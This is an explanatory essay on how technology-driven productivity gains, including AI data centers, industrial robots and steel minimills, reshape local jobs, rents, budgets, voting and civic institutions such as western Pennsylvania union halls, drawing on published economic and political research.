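# What AI-Driven Productivity Gains Do to Local Communities and Local Political Power

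## How a productivity gain changes a place

Like many earlier technologies, artificial intelligence raises productivity, which means it yields more output from the same amount of labor. Economists mostly measure such gains nationally, as economic growth, but the local effects are more uneven. One town loses the office or factory whose work a machine now does, another fills with well-paid newcomers, and a third gets a data center. These changes matter most to place-based communities, meaning people who are tied to one locality by homes, jobs, relatives and shared institutions and cannot move without loss. They also matter for politics, because the companies behind a technology become employers, taxpayers and donors in particular places, and officials there have some power over them. Most of the evidence is American, and the local governments discussed here are US cities and counties.

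### Replacement, concentration and hosting

The most familiar way a productivity gain changes a place is through machines replacing local workers, as industrial robots did in car plants. The plant may well produce more than before, but if its owners and customers live elsewhere, most of the benefit goes elsewhere too. The loss spreads beyond the plant because people without a paycheck spend less on haircuts and restaurant meals. Economists measure this link with a local multiplier, the number of other local jobs that follow from one new job in an exporting industry (one that sells outside the area). When an exporting job disappears, other local jobs are lost too.

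When the gains are concentrated in one place, the companies that make or exploit the technology hire highly paid people there, and some founders and shareholders grow rich. Their spending creates work for cooks, nurses and builders through the multiplier effect, though estimates of how many such jobs each technology job brings vary considerably. These high earners also compete for a limited number of homes.

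Hosting a data center has different effects. The data centers discussed here are buildings full of computers that mostly train and run AI models. They use land, electricity and often water, but employ few people once built, so they add little demand for housing and have only a small multiplier effect on the local economy. The places that host them mainly gain tax revenue.

A region can experience more than one of these changes. A metropolitan area might lose clerical jobs to AI while AI companies fill its downtown, and a net employment figure would hide both.

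Concentration causes more trouble because well-paid work is spread unevenly across places, for reasons the economist Alfred Marshall set out in 1890. A specialist runs less risk in a city where a dozen employers might hire her, and an employer runs less risk where hundreds of such specialists already live. Suppliers, lawyers and investors who know the trade set up nearby. People spread methods when they change jobs or talk to each other. Each arrival makes the place a little more useful to the next one, so an early lead can last for decades, even after rents become painfully high.

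Clustering also affects how seriously officials should take an exit threat, a company's stated or implied readiness to leave if a government taxes or regulates it. A firm that hires from a cluster loses that hiring pool if it leaves. A data center developer can often choose another county at modest cost before breaking ground. Once the data center is built, it stays where it is, but the developer can build the next one elsewhere.

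### Wages, rents and who can stay

Because workers can move between cities, wages and rents in one city depend on those in others. Sherwin Rosen and Jennifer Roback explained how in papers published in 1979 and 1982, and much of the later research starts from their model. In the model, when firms in one city become more productive, they can pay more, so wages there rise. People move in for the higher wages, and their demand for housing raises rents. The inflow stops when the higher rent cancels the higher wage for someone deciding whether to come. For a person who spends 30% of income on rent, a 20% higher rent cancels a 6% higher wage. The latest newcomers are then no better off than they were before they moved, and much of the city's gain has gone to the people who owned the land.

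The simplest version of the model assumes that moving is free, which is not true for people with deep local ties. *Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* adapts Roback's model to places in decline by letting the housing stock respond less to falling demand than to rising demand, because houses are durable. When jobs disappear, housing becomes cheap, which together with transfer payments may give low-skill workers a reason to stay. College graduates respond more strongly to wage differences between places. A town where AI replaces workers may therefore keep its poorer residents and lose many of those with good prospects elsewhere.

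In a growing city, the rise in rents depends on how readily builders add homes and how readily households make do with less space. Housing supply elasticity is the percentage by which the housing stock grows when prices rise by 1%. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which the amount of housing that people want falls when prices rise by 1%. If demand shifts upward, rent has to rise until extra building and extra economizing together absorb the shift. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, derive the standard formula. If nothing disturbs construction itself, it comes to this:

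percentage rise in rent = percentage shift in demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose housing demand shifts up by 10% in two hypothetical cities, both with a demand elasticity of 0.7. In the first, supply elasticity is 0.3, so rent rises by 10 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7), or 10%, and the housing stock grows by 3%. In the second, supply elasticity is 2, so rent rises by 10 ÷ (2 + 0.7), or 3.7%, and the stock grows by 7.4%. A service worker in each city gets a 2% raise and spends 40% of income on rent. The rent increase costs the first worker 4% of income, for a net loss of about 2%. It costs the second about 1.5%, for a net gain of about 0.5%. In a pure Rosen-Roback model, the first worker's loss could not last, but only because cooks and cleaners would leave the city until restaurants and offices had to pay more.

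Saiz (2010), in *The Geographic Determinants of Housing Supply*, used satellite data on slopes and water to estimate how much land was buildable in each US metropolitan area. He found an average supply elasticity of 1.75, with values below 1 in coastal California, New York and Boston. Baum-Snow and Han (2024), in *The Microgeography of Housing Supply*, found an average of only 0.3 for housing units across urban neighborhoods, but a neighborhood is a much smaller market than a metropolitan area, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Elasticities seem to be falling. Baum-Snow and Duranton (2025), in *Housing Supply and Housing Affordability*, attribute a sharp decline to stricter land-use rules and a shortage of buildable land in good locations. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) find that building has slowed even in Sunbelt metros that economists once considered easy to build in. Miami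 had the fastest price growth from 2000 to 2024 among the twenty metropolitan areas in a leading price index.

Researchers disagree about how much these measured differences between cities explain. Louie and colleagues used four standard measures, including Saiz's, to sort metropolitan areas into more and less constrained groups, then compared how housing responded to income growth from 2000 to 2020. They found the same growth in prices, rents, housing units and population in both groups, with a supply elasticity of around one in each. If the measures were right, a given rise in income should have produced more homes in the less constrained cities and higher prices in the more constrained ones. With a supply elasticity of 1, rent in the invented example rises by 5.9% everywhere, which costs the service worker about 2.4% of income and leaves a net loss of about 0.4% after the raise.

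Critics object that population growth depends on how much a city builds, so income growth does not measure demand alone. Louie and colleagues reply that any change in demand moves prices and quantities along the city's supply curve, so the ratio of the two movements still gives the slope. For that ratio to be misleading, something would have to push supply outward in the constrained cities just when their incomes grew. San Francisco's builders, for instance, would have needed productivity gains over Austin's of just the right size to mask the difference between the two cities' supply curves, which seems unlikely. Louie and colleagues do not deny that extra homes lower rents. In a 2026 revision, they suggest that part of the explanation is that households demand better housing as well as more of it.

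*The wider impacts of high-technology employment* (2017), however, compared US cities and found that growth in technology jobs slightly raised local service workers' wages, adjusted for living costs, except where housing supply was highly inelastic, where it lowered them. This result fits the two invented cities well and is hard to reconcile with identical rent responses across cities. The disagreement is only about which elasticity to put into the formula for a given city. A label such as "inelastic" is therefore weak evidence of how a boom affected tenants, and observed rents and moves are much better evidence.

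### What cities and counties control

US local governments control how land is used by zoning it for housing, offices or industry and by issuing or refusing building permits. They also collect about $886 billion a year in taxes, or one in seven US tax dollars, according to *How Local Governments Raise Revenue* (Jefferson and Hendricks, 2024). Three-fourths of that comes from property taxes, 18% from sales and excise taxes and 6% from income taxes. Some places also tax business equipment, which for a data center means the computers.

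Baum-Snow and Duranton point out that the same jurisdictions typically write the land-use rules, run schools and police, and levy the property tax that pays for these services. A cheap apartment brings in less tax than its occupants cost in services, so a municipality has a financial reason to use zoning to keep it out. A data center looks financially attractive because it has a high taxable value and adds no students to local schools.

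States delegate all of this power to local governments. Nolon (2020) traces local control of land use to the enabling acts that states adopted in the early twentieth century. A city's other powers depend on which of two doctrines its state follows. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers that the state has granted, and courts resolve doubts against it. Under home rule, as the Mid-America Regional Council's *Resources on Local Government Authority* (2024) explains, a local government has every power that the state has not expressly prohibited and that does not conflict with state law. Many states moved toward home rule in the early 1900s, according to the National League of Cities' *Cities 101 Delegation of Power*, partly because cities could do little without permission from legislatures that met only briefly every two years.

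A city with home rule is still open to preemption, in which a higher government removes a lower government's power to make rules on a subject. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Easing State Restraints on Local Taxing Power Can Strengthen Democracy* criticizes state laws that target local taxes on plastic bags, sugary drinks and ride-sharing, along with strict limits on property taxes. The federal Constitution gives a city little protection from its own state. Pennsylvania merged the city of Allegheny into Pittsburgh, its larger neighbor, over the protests of Allegheny residents. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court left it to the state's own legislature and courts to judge whether the merger statute was wise and fair. The National League of Cities (2020) has proposed a model article for state constitutions that includes a presumption against preemption.

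The federal government can in turn override states and cities. Federal banking agencies did so in the 1990s and early 2000s, when they exempted national banks and federal thrifts from state mortgage laws. So a company that loses an argument with a city can take it to the state government, and then to Congress or a federal agency.

### Three harms and the evidence for them

Housing displacement occurs when eviction or rising costs cause residents to make a move they would not otherwise have made. It is hard to measure because tenants move often in any city, so a count of departures during a boom is weak evidence of displacement without an estimate of how many would have left anyway. A household that stays and cuts other spending to cover a higher rent has not been displaced, though it is still worse off.

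A place can also lose its community institutions, the lasting local bodies (a union branch, a newspaper, a church, a tenants' group) through which residents meet, learn and act. This loss matters politically because their members and staff are often the people who read the county budget and attend hearings. Newspapers have closed in thriving towns as well as declining ones, so a closure after a plant's layoffs may have had another cause.

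Governance capture occurs when a government repeatedly favors one company or industry over its residents' interests because of money, dependence or control of information. It is the hardest of the three to establish. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examined 41 regulations and guidance documents at the US Food and Drug Administration and found that interest groups that had missed their goals were more likely to call the process captured, even when everyone used the same definition.

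Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could refute. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. For a county with a data center, the public interest might be that the company pays at least what it costs the county in roads, water and power lines. The shift would be a series of waivers or tax breaks that leave the company paying less than that and that other applicants do not get. Evidence of the company's role could be a donation before a changed vote, an ordinance its lawyers drafted, a threat to build elsewhere, or water figures it kept from the public.

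Showing that a company benefits from a regulation and had a motive to influence it is not enough to prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of early capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested observer expected and is not direct evidence of what the commission did. They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the public still gains from a regulation, but less than it should. For example, a noise rule that is loosened for one company may protect the neighbors better than no rule.

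They acknowledge that this high bar may miss some real capture. It also excludes a county that is lenient with its largest taxpayer without being asked, since no company acted. Residents get the same decision either way, so the broader term "governance capture" includes fiscal dependence, which is a public budget's reliance on revenue from one industry. But the dependence must have changed decisions, as when officials cite the revenue to waive a rule that they still enforce on smaller businesses. A large share of the budget alone shows only a risk of capture.

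Voters may also want what the company wants. They may prefer the jobs or the lower tax rate and accept the noise, and a council that goes along with them is doing its job. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to count as capture when it comes through elections. The difference between agreement and capture is whether residents knew the terms and had a real chance to refuse them. If a council publishes the tax agreement, holds hearings, approves the project and keeps its seats at the next election, agreement is the better explanation. If its members sign nondisclosure agreements and name the company only after the vote, residents had no chance to agree. Heavy campaign spending by the company makes a case harder to judge, and it then helps to know what positions the candidates held before the spending began.

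## Industrial robots in American manufacturing regions, 1990–2007

Industrial robots are the best-measured case of machines replacing local workers. They run without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. The United States had about 0.4 industrial robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 by the late 2000s. The car industry used 38% of them, so a few regions had far more than the average. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used this unevenness to estimate how robots affected local employment and wages, and much of the later research on robots and local life uses their method.

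### When a robot costs jobs

In their model, an industry makes its product by completing many tasks in fixed proportions. Extra paint on a car, for example, does not make up for a missing weld. Robots can do some of the tasks, and people do the rest.

When robots become able to do more tasks, they displace the people who were doing them. This displacement effect equals the share of tasks that robots take over divided by the share that people were doing. If people did 80% of the tasks and robots take over another 4 percentage points, displacement is 4 ÷ 80, or 5% of the industry's jobs. But automation also lowers costs, which makes the economy richer and raises demand for labor in every task that people still do (the productivity effect). The industry's product also becomes cheaper relative to other goods, so customers buy more of it and the industry hires people for the tasks it has not automated.

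The effect of robots on total employment depends largely on how much money they save. A robot that costs nearly as much as the worker it replaces still eliminates the job, but it frees little money to spend elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the typical saving at about 30%, which in their model is too little to offset the jobs lost.

The model also predicts that machinery which helps workers without taking over their tasks should raise employment. A test of this prediction added measures of total capital and of computer equipment to the comparison of places. Neither had a negative effect on jobs or wages, and the estimated effect of robots hardly changed. That estimate is therefore unlikely to reflect the effect of investment in general.

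### Measuring a zone's exposure

Nobody had counted robots place by place, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred where they went. Their unit was the commuting zone, a group of US counties within which most residents both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure, a measure of how much of its work robots could affect given its mix of industries:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs at the start × industry's adjusted rise in robots per thousand workers)

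The adjustment removes the robots that an industry would have added just by growing. Suppose carmakers nationally start with 10 robots per thousand workers, add 52 more per thousand and raise their output by 20%. Growth alone would have added 2 (20% of 10), so the adjusted rise is 50.

A hypothetical zone has 300,000 working-age residents, 180,000 of whom have jobs. Carmakers, with an adjusted rise of 50 robots per thousand workers, employ 4% of those with jobs. Makers of metal and plastic goods, with an adjusted rise of 10, employ another 10%, and everyone else works in places with practically no robots. The zone's exposure is 0.04 × 50 + 0.10 × 10 = 3 robots per thousand workers, or 540 robots in all. Among real zones, parts of Kentucky and Tennessee had exposures between 2 and 5, and parts of the Rust Belt had exposures between 5 and 10. Pittsburgh's and Omaha's exposures differed by about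 1.

A simple comparison of high- and low-exposure zones could mislead, because American companies may have bought robots for reasons that also reduced employment. Carmakers, for example, might have automated because their unions had won higher wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American adoption from adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead in robotics. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern might not resemble the American one. They combined the European figures with each zone's job mix in 1970, well before robots spread. A wage dispute in Michigan cannot explain why Danish and Italian factories bought robots, so adoption trends shared by the two continents more plausibly came from the technology.

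The method would still fail if some other shock had hit the same industries on both continents and also led them to automate. Foreign competition is the most obvious such shock, but controlling for imports from China and Mexico, offshoring, and exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea changed the estimates little.

They also tested whether the zones that later got robots were already declining. Between 1970 and 1990, each extra robot per thousand workers of later exposure was associated with a change of 0.006 percentage points in the employment rate, which is practically zero. After 1990, it was associated with a fall of 0.45 points. These estimates give more weight to populous zones. When every zone counts equally, the fall is 0.22 points before 1990 and 0.52 points after. The 0.22 estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it leaves some doubt about whether small zones were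 on the same path as the others before the robots came.

### Local losses and the national figure

With European adoption as the predictor, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure. In the invented zone, three robots per thousand workers lower the employment rate by 1.17 points and wages by about 2.3%. The lower employment rate means about 3,500 fewer jobs among 300,000 people, or 6.5 fewer jobs for each of the 540 robots.

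The estimate that each robot displaces six people includes many jobs outside manufacturing. Manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 of the 0.45-point fall in employment in the simpler estimate. Much of the rest came from construction, shops and personal services, as one would expect from the local multiplier. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no clear change in non-wage income, probably because many of the owners who profited from the robots lived elsewhere. House prices and rents fell. Few people seem to have left, since population decline accounts for only about a quarter of the drop in total employment, and that estimate is imprecise.

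The national effect is smaller than the local one. Comparing zones with each other misses any benefit they all share. Robots in Michigan make cars cheaper in Florida and raise the incomes of shareholders in many states. To count these benefits, Acemoglu and Restrepo added trade between zones to their model. In the expanded model, one more robot per thousand workers nationwide lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot, compared with 756,000 if the local losses are added up.

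The national average loss of 0.2 points is a poor guide to what happened in either a zone without robots or the invented zone. The gap between 0.39 and 0.2 reflects benefits shared across zones. If those benefits spread evenly, the robots that arrived between 1993 and 2007 raised the employment rate by about 0.19 points in a zone that had none of them. The invented zone would get the same gain, leaving it with a loss of 0.98 points, or about 2,900 jobs, instead of 1.17 points.

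The local figures come fairly directly from the data, but the national ones depend on assumptions, such as the 30% cost saving and one robot doing the work of three people. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution with the national figures. They also calculate that Chinese imports had about two and a half times as large an effect on local employment as robots did.

### How much depends on the car industry

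The method compares 722 commuting zones, which differ in exposure to robots mainly because some of them make cars. The car industry's share of local jobs explains 67% of the variation in exposure, and the industry carries between 50% and 90% of the weight in the main estimates. Anything else that happened to car regions in those years, such as bad management decisions at Detroit carmakers, could be mistaken for an effect of robots.

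To test whether the car industry alone explained the job losses, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of its robots separately from those in other industries. One more car-industry robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points, and one more robot per thousand workers in other industries lowered it by 0.37, a difference well within the margin of error. The conclusion also held when they excluded Detroit, the most exposed zone. This is good evidence that the job losses were not due only to robots in the car industry.

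The precision of the estimates is less settled. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, applied the same method to the years 2004 to 2016 and calculated that the nineteen industries in the data provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If two hundred zones make car parts and all rise and fall with that industry, they provide less evidence than two hundred independent zones would. Acemoglu and Restrepo had recalculated their margins of error with a procedure designed for this problem and found no systematic difference. But Altindag and colleagues point out that the procedure assumes many unrelated industry shocks, and it produced suspiciously small margins when they applied it to their own data. The direction of the effect before 2007 is therefore more certain than its exact size.

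For the later period, 2004 to 2016, however, Altindag and colleagues found no fall in employment in exposed zones, and their margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 0.02 points per robot. Among people aged 55 to 64, employment rose by 0.28 points. Losses early in the period gave way to gains after about 2010. Applications for federal disability insurance fell by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents for each extra robot per thousand workers, possibly because robots took over strenuous work or because older workers kept their jobs. For the earlier period, by contrast, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that use of disability and retirement benefits rose.

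These results make it hard to treat six lost jobs per robot as a constant, though they do not overturn the estimates for 1990 to 2007. The two teams also disagree about some of the same years, since Acemoglu and Restrepo still found a loss of 0.34 points per robot for 2000 to 2014. Part of the later recovery may be due to the car industry, which collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then rebounded. That would turn losses into gains in car regions whatever robots did. But the fall in disability applications persists when Altindag and colleagues control for changes in local car employment.

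European research gives more reason to doubt that robots must shrink local employment. Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots eliminated factory jobs in Germany, but business services added enough jobs to prevent a net local loss. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) notes that other European studies also did not find the job losses seen in the United States. Studies of French and Spanish companies found that those that bought robots grew at their competitors' expense, so a factory's robots may help its own town but hurt a rival factory's town. In the American zones before 2007, no other group of occupations grew to take in the displaced workers.

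### Budgets, crime, deaths and departures

Falling house prices and wages should eventually reduce tax revenue. In *Industrial automation and local public goods*, Spreen, Wang and Yang (2025) found that US state and local governments more exposed to automation had significantly lower revenue and spending per resident than less exposed ones. Most of the cut was in school spending, and students' test scores were also lower.

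School spending fell mainly because state support dropped, more than because of local property taxes. A district can therefore lose teaching posts partly because factories elsewhere in its state adopted robots, and its own school board can do little about that. Lower spending may not account for the whole decline in test scores, since children whose parents lose work may do worse at school even if its budget stays the same.

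*Robots and Crime* (Liang, Sabia and Dave, 2025) follows arrests in US counties from 1993 to 2010. It uses European robot adoption to predict where robots went and compares each county with itself over time. For 2004 to 2010, when US robot counts by industry are available, one more robot per thousand workers raised property crime arrests by 4% to 5% but did not change violent crime arrests, which suggests that people stole to replace lost income. Arrest trends in more and less exposed counties were similar before robots spread.

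Arrests depend on the police as well as on offenders, so Liang and colleagues also examined police resources and reported incidents, and concluded that changes in policing could not explain the result. The 2008 recession is a more serious concern because it falls in the middle of the shorter period and hit car-making counties hard. However, in a version of the analysis that starts in 1993, robots outside the car industry had a larger effect than those inside it. Liang and colleagues estimated that the additional crime cost the United States about $322 million, less than 0.01% of the figure they cite for the country's annual cost of crime.

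In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) estimated the effect of automation on death rates by age and sex, again using differences in robot adoption that local conditions should not have caused. They found that automation between 1993 and 2007 raised mortality among both men and women aged 45 to 54. The increase included deaths from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

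Other findings support part of this. Gihleb and colleagues (2022), whose work Liang and colleagues summarize, also found more deaths involving drugs and alcohol where robots spread. They found no meaningful effect on suicide, and they found fewer injuries at work, which benefits those who kept their jobs. In *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019) compared manufacturing counties where a car assembly plant closed between 1999 and 2016 with counties whose plants stayed open, so they did not need an exposure formula. Opioid deaths rose significantly more in the counties where a plant had closed. Plants close for many reasons besides automation, so this supports the link from lost work to overdoses but not the link from robots to lost work.

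*Robotization, internal migration, and rural decline* (Bekhtiar 2025) studies migration within Austria, measuring moves into and out of rural and urban areas separately. Robots led people to leave exposed rural areas, mostly for cities, and explained roughly a quarter of all net migration from the countryside to cities. This response is much clearer than in the American data. Both findings could hold if American workers are less willing or able to move, or if commuting zones that combine a city with its surroundings hide moves between the two. Either outcome harms a place-based community, which loses members when people leave and has a smaller budget to support those who stay without work.

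### Who votes, and for whom

A place that loses jobs can still use its votes to demand help. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) examined how robot exposure affected turnout in federal elections. They measured changes in the number of votes cast in each county from 2000 to 2008 and from 2008 to 2016, adjusting for the number of adult citizens. An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure lowered turnout in presidential elections by 1 percentage point. The average rise in robots over eight years meant about a million fewer voters nationally.

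Competition from Chinese imports reduced household incomes by about as much as robots did, but it did not reduce turnout in presidential elections, and it increased turnout in House elections. Lost income alone therefore does not explain why people in robot-exposed places stopped voting. In an online experiment, Chugunova and colleagues asked people about layoffs caused by automation or by imports. Respondents considered both equally important, but they saw the automation layoffs as more inevitable and thought the federal government was less able to address them. People have less reason to vote if they believe that no government can help.

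Robots also seem to have affected how people voted in the 2016 presidential election. Frey, Berger and Chen (*Political Machinery*, 2018) compared local labor markets and found that support for Donald Trump was higher where exposure to robots had risen more, after controlling for trade and offshoring. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election.

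The three-state calculation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point and almost any factor that moved a few voters could have decided them. Car regions also had other reasons to vote differently that year. Trump campaigned on factory jobs and attacked carmakers for building plants in Mexico, which could win votes in a car town whether or not its plant had bought robots. Controlling for actual trade losses does not remove the effect of that message. The turnout result makes the vote harder still to interpret, because a candidate's share rises when opponents stay home as well as when they change sides.

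Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) avoided some of these problems by studying individuals in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they predicted which jobs someone of that age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread. They didn't use the person's current job because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now be driving a van. They then combined how easily robots could do the predicted jobs with the pace of robot adoption in the person's country. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties, were less satisfied with democracy, and had a weaker sense that they could influence politics.

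This approach does not rely on a few car regions, but it predicts people's jobs from traits such as education and sex, and men without degrees may have moved to the right for cultural reasons rather than because of automation. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig controlled for attitudes such as nativism and traditionalism, and the link between automation exposure and radical-right support remained. How much these controls help depends on how well surveys measure those attitudes. If automation makes people more hostile to immigrants, controlling for hostility would also hide part of its effect.

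These results help in interpreting the German employment figures. A region can keep as many jobs as before even though many people there have lost good ones, and comparisons between regions average those people together with everyone else. Political discontent may therefore be high even where net employment looks healthy.

Despite their discontent, American regions more exposed to robots appear to have lost political power. *Unions and robots* finds that as union membership declined, members of Congress from more exposed districts became less likely to vote the way unions wanted. Chugunova and colleagues found that campaigns ran fewer and cheaper television advertisements in regions exposed to automation. When those advertisements mentioned unemployment, they were more likely to connect it with foreign trade.

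## Steel-town union halls and local newspapers

When productivity rises, a place can lose local institutions as well as jobs and wages. Steelworkers in western Pennsylvania once had union halls where they met, celebrated and learned whom to vote for. The halls depended on dues from workers the steel industry later stopped needing. Most American towns also had a newspaper that reported on local officials, but these papers relied heavily on classified ads, which a website later ran almost for free.

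### How steel kept its output and lost its workers

American steelmakers employed about 500,000 people in 1960 and 100,000 in 2000, but their production fell only from 130 million tons to 110 million. Output per worker rose from about 260 tons a year to 1,100. At the 1960 rate, the steel produced in 2000 would have required about 423,000 workers. Lower output therefore accounts for roughly 77,000 of the 400,000 lost jobs, and higher output per worker for the other 323,000.

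*Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) traces much of the steel industry's productivity growth to the minimill, a new kind of plant. An older, integrated mill makes iron from ore, coke and limestone in a blast furnace, then turns the iron into steel in a second furnace. A minimill mostly melts scrap in an electric arc furnace and can operate efficiently at a much smaller size.

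In a study that followed individual steel plants from 1963 to 2002, total factor productivity (output relative to labor, materials and equipment combined) rose by 22%. About 44% of the rise came directly from minimills, which took business from less productive integrated mills and also improved over time. Competition was fiercest in steel bars, where minimills' share of hot-rolled production rose from 24% in 1977 to 81% in 2002. Integrated mills that specialized in bars were much more likely to close than those that specialized in sheet steel, which minimills took longer to learn to make. As the weakest integrated mills closed, the group's average productivity rose.

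Collard-Wexler and De Loecker compare industries and calculate that foreign competition, the usual alternative explanation, accounts for at most a third of steel's productivity growth. Imports took a growing share of the American steel market, but that share grew more slowly than in manufacturing as a whole. This does not rule out direct job losses from imports, since an American steelworker can lose a job to a foreign sale without anyone becoming more productive.

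Bad management is harder to exclude. If it were the main problem, the productivity gap between integrated mills and minimills should be much smaller when the comparison is restricted to mills owned by the same company in the same year. But minimills were 8.4% more productive with that restriction and 7.4% more productive without it. Companies might still have put their best plant managers in their minimills. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker think this is improbable, but they had no historical records of plant management to check.

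This is good evidence about the industry over forty years but weaker evidence about one town in 1982. Steel shipments fell from about $100 billion in the early 1970s to $40 billion a decade later, and the mill towns along the Monongahela River near Pittsburgh collapsed during that slump. National tonnage then grew by about 30% between 1982 and 2002, but the industry needed far fewer workers to produce it, and a smaller share of them worked in the Midwest and Pennsylvania. So the slump probably explains when many mills closed, and higher productivity helps explain why the jobs never came back.

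Minimills saved steel buyers an estimated $9 billion to $11 billion a year through lower prices. That estimate does not include the losses of the 400,000 workers affected by the change.

### What happened in the union halls

The United Steelworkers organized its members into locals, usually one for each plant. Newman and Skocpol studied these locals and other unions in twenty western Pennsylvania counties for *Rust Belt Union Blues* (2023). Scout troops and alcohol support groups met in the steelworkers' halls, and families held weddings there, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why so many blue-collar workers drifted away from Democratic Party* (2023). One hall had a basketball court. Newman recalls in *The Evolving Politics of the Rust Belt “Union Man”* that union publications explained hunting rules and how to claim federal benefits.

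The halls also connected workers to the rest of the town. In the Niskanen Center interview *The decline of union Democrats* (2023), Newman and Skocpol describe steelworkers who belonged to Polish or Lithuanian clubs, wives who ran union auxiliaries, and clergy who wrote pro-labor articles for union newsletters. Many members were lukewarm about the union's political work, judging from a 1955 survey and retirees' memories. But almost everyone in the survey wanted the local to take part in community life.

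Newman and Skocpol argue that this social life, more than official endorsements, kept steelworkers voting for Democrats. Workers voted Democratic out of loyalty to friends and coworkers, and a man who openly backed a Republican could expect an argument. If they are right, a union can keep its members, dues and lobbyists and still lose its influence over votes once people stop spending time together.

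Accounts of the book differ on how many locals and halls the region had in the 1960s. *The Decline of the Rust Belt and the Loss of Community* (Garrow, 2024) quotes 143 locals. Charlotte Rosen's critical review for the Cleveland Review of Books, *Working Class Unionism; Some Exclusions Apply*, gives at least 119, of which 68 had halls, while the Harvard Gazette counts 37 halls. They agree that 16 locals and eight working halls remain. In Aliquippa, the local had occupied a grand former bank downtown. By 2023 the building was vacant, and its owner had recently listed it for $450,000.

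Gun clubs and large churches took over some of the halls' social role. More than 250 gun organizations affiliated with the National Rifle Association (NRA) now operate in or within 100 miles of the region, and six megachurches each draw over 2,000 people a week. Gun clubs host bingo nights and holiday parties, as union halls did. Old union newsletters had whole sections on hunting, but hunters now hear about politics from the NRA rather than from the union, as their fathers had. Some surviving union locals have started their own gun clubs to compete.

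Votes moved in the same direction. Democrats were competitive in more than ten of the twenty counties through the mid-1980s. In the four presidential elections before the book came out, they were competitive in only two, those containing Pittsburgh and Erie.

### How far the Pennsylvania evidence goes

The evidence that losing union halls changed these votes is descriptive. Newman and Skocpol combined about 50 interviews with archives, newsletters and maps of where groups used to meet. Newman also tallied bumper stickers in the employee parking lots of three industrial facilities, including a unionized steel mill. Stickers about gun rights and Republican candidates were the most common. Only 12% of stickers had a union theme, and 1% supported Democratic candidates. Nobody had counted stickers in the 1960s, so she asked retired steelworkers what they remembered. They were not surprised by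 her tally and recalled a time when workers did not openly support Republicans. Newman calls the measure far from perfect, and people who put stickers on their cars may well have stronger views than those who don't.

Electricians offer a partial comparison. Their union assigns members to construction jobs through local hiring halls, so they have to stay in contact with it as they move between sites. It also seems to have kept up more social communication with its members than the steelworkers' union did. Newman and Skocpol suggest that electricians may have stayed closer to the Democratic Party as a result. Both groups lived through the same national arguments about race, guns and immigration, so a political difference between them would suggest that the unions mattered. But electricians' work also survived much better than steelworkers' work, so the comparison cannot separate the effect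 of a livelier union from that of a steady paycheck.

Migration also makes the county results harder to interpret. Newman and Skocpol describe a mass exodus of workers after the mills closed. If young union families left and older or more conservative residents stayed, a county could turn Republican without many people changing their minds.

Rosen objects that the book generalizes from a small sample of mostly white men in one region to national politics. She cites research showing that most of Donald Trump's supporters in 2016 were middle class or affluent. She also cites an analysis of five Midwestern and Rust Belt states, including Pennsylvania. It found that Democrats lost 1.17 million voters with incomes below $50,000 between 2012 and 2016, while Republicans gained only 335,000. Many of the missing voters presumably stayed home, which fits the lower turnout in counties more exposed to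 robots. Her objection weakens the book's national claims more than its account of western Pennsylvania.

Towns also don't lose political power simply by voting Republican. Pennsylvania is closely contested, and Skocpol credits Joe Biden's 2020 victory there partly to campaigning in places that Hillary Clinton had neglected. But a visiting candidate is a poor substitute for the organization these towns lost, which had staff, a building and thousands of members, and could press officials between elections.

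### Putnam's other explanations

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam found that Americans had been dropping out of clubs, churches and unions for decades, in prosperous suburbs as well as in steel towns. By his rough estimate, about half of the decline came from the gradual replacement of an unusually civic generation by less engaged ones, and perhaps a quarter came from television. He estimated that pressures of time and money, including those on two-career families, accounted for about a tenth, as did suburban sprawl with its longer commutes. On this view, many union halls would have emptied even if every mill had stayed open.

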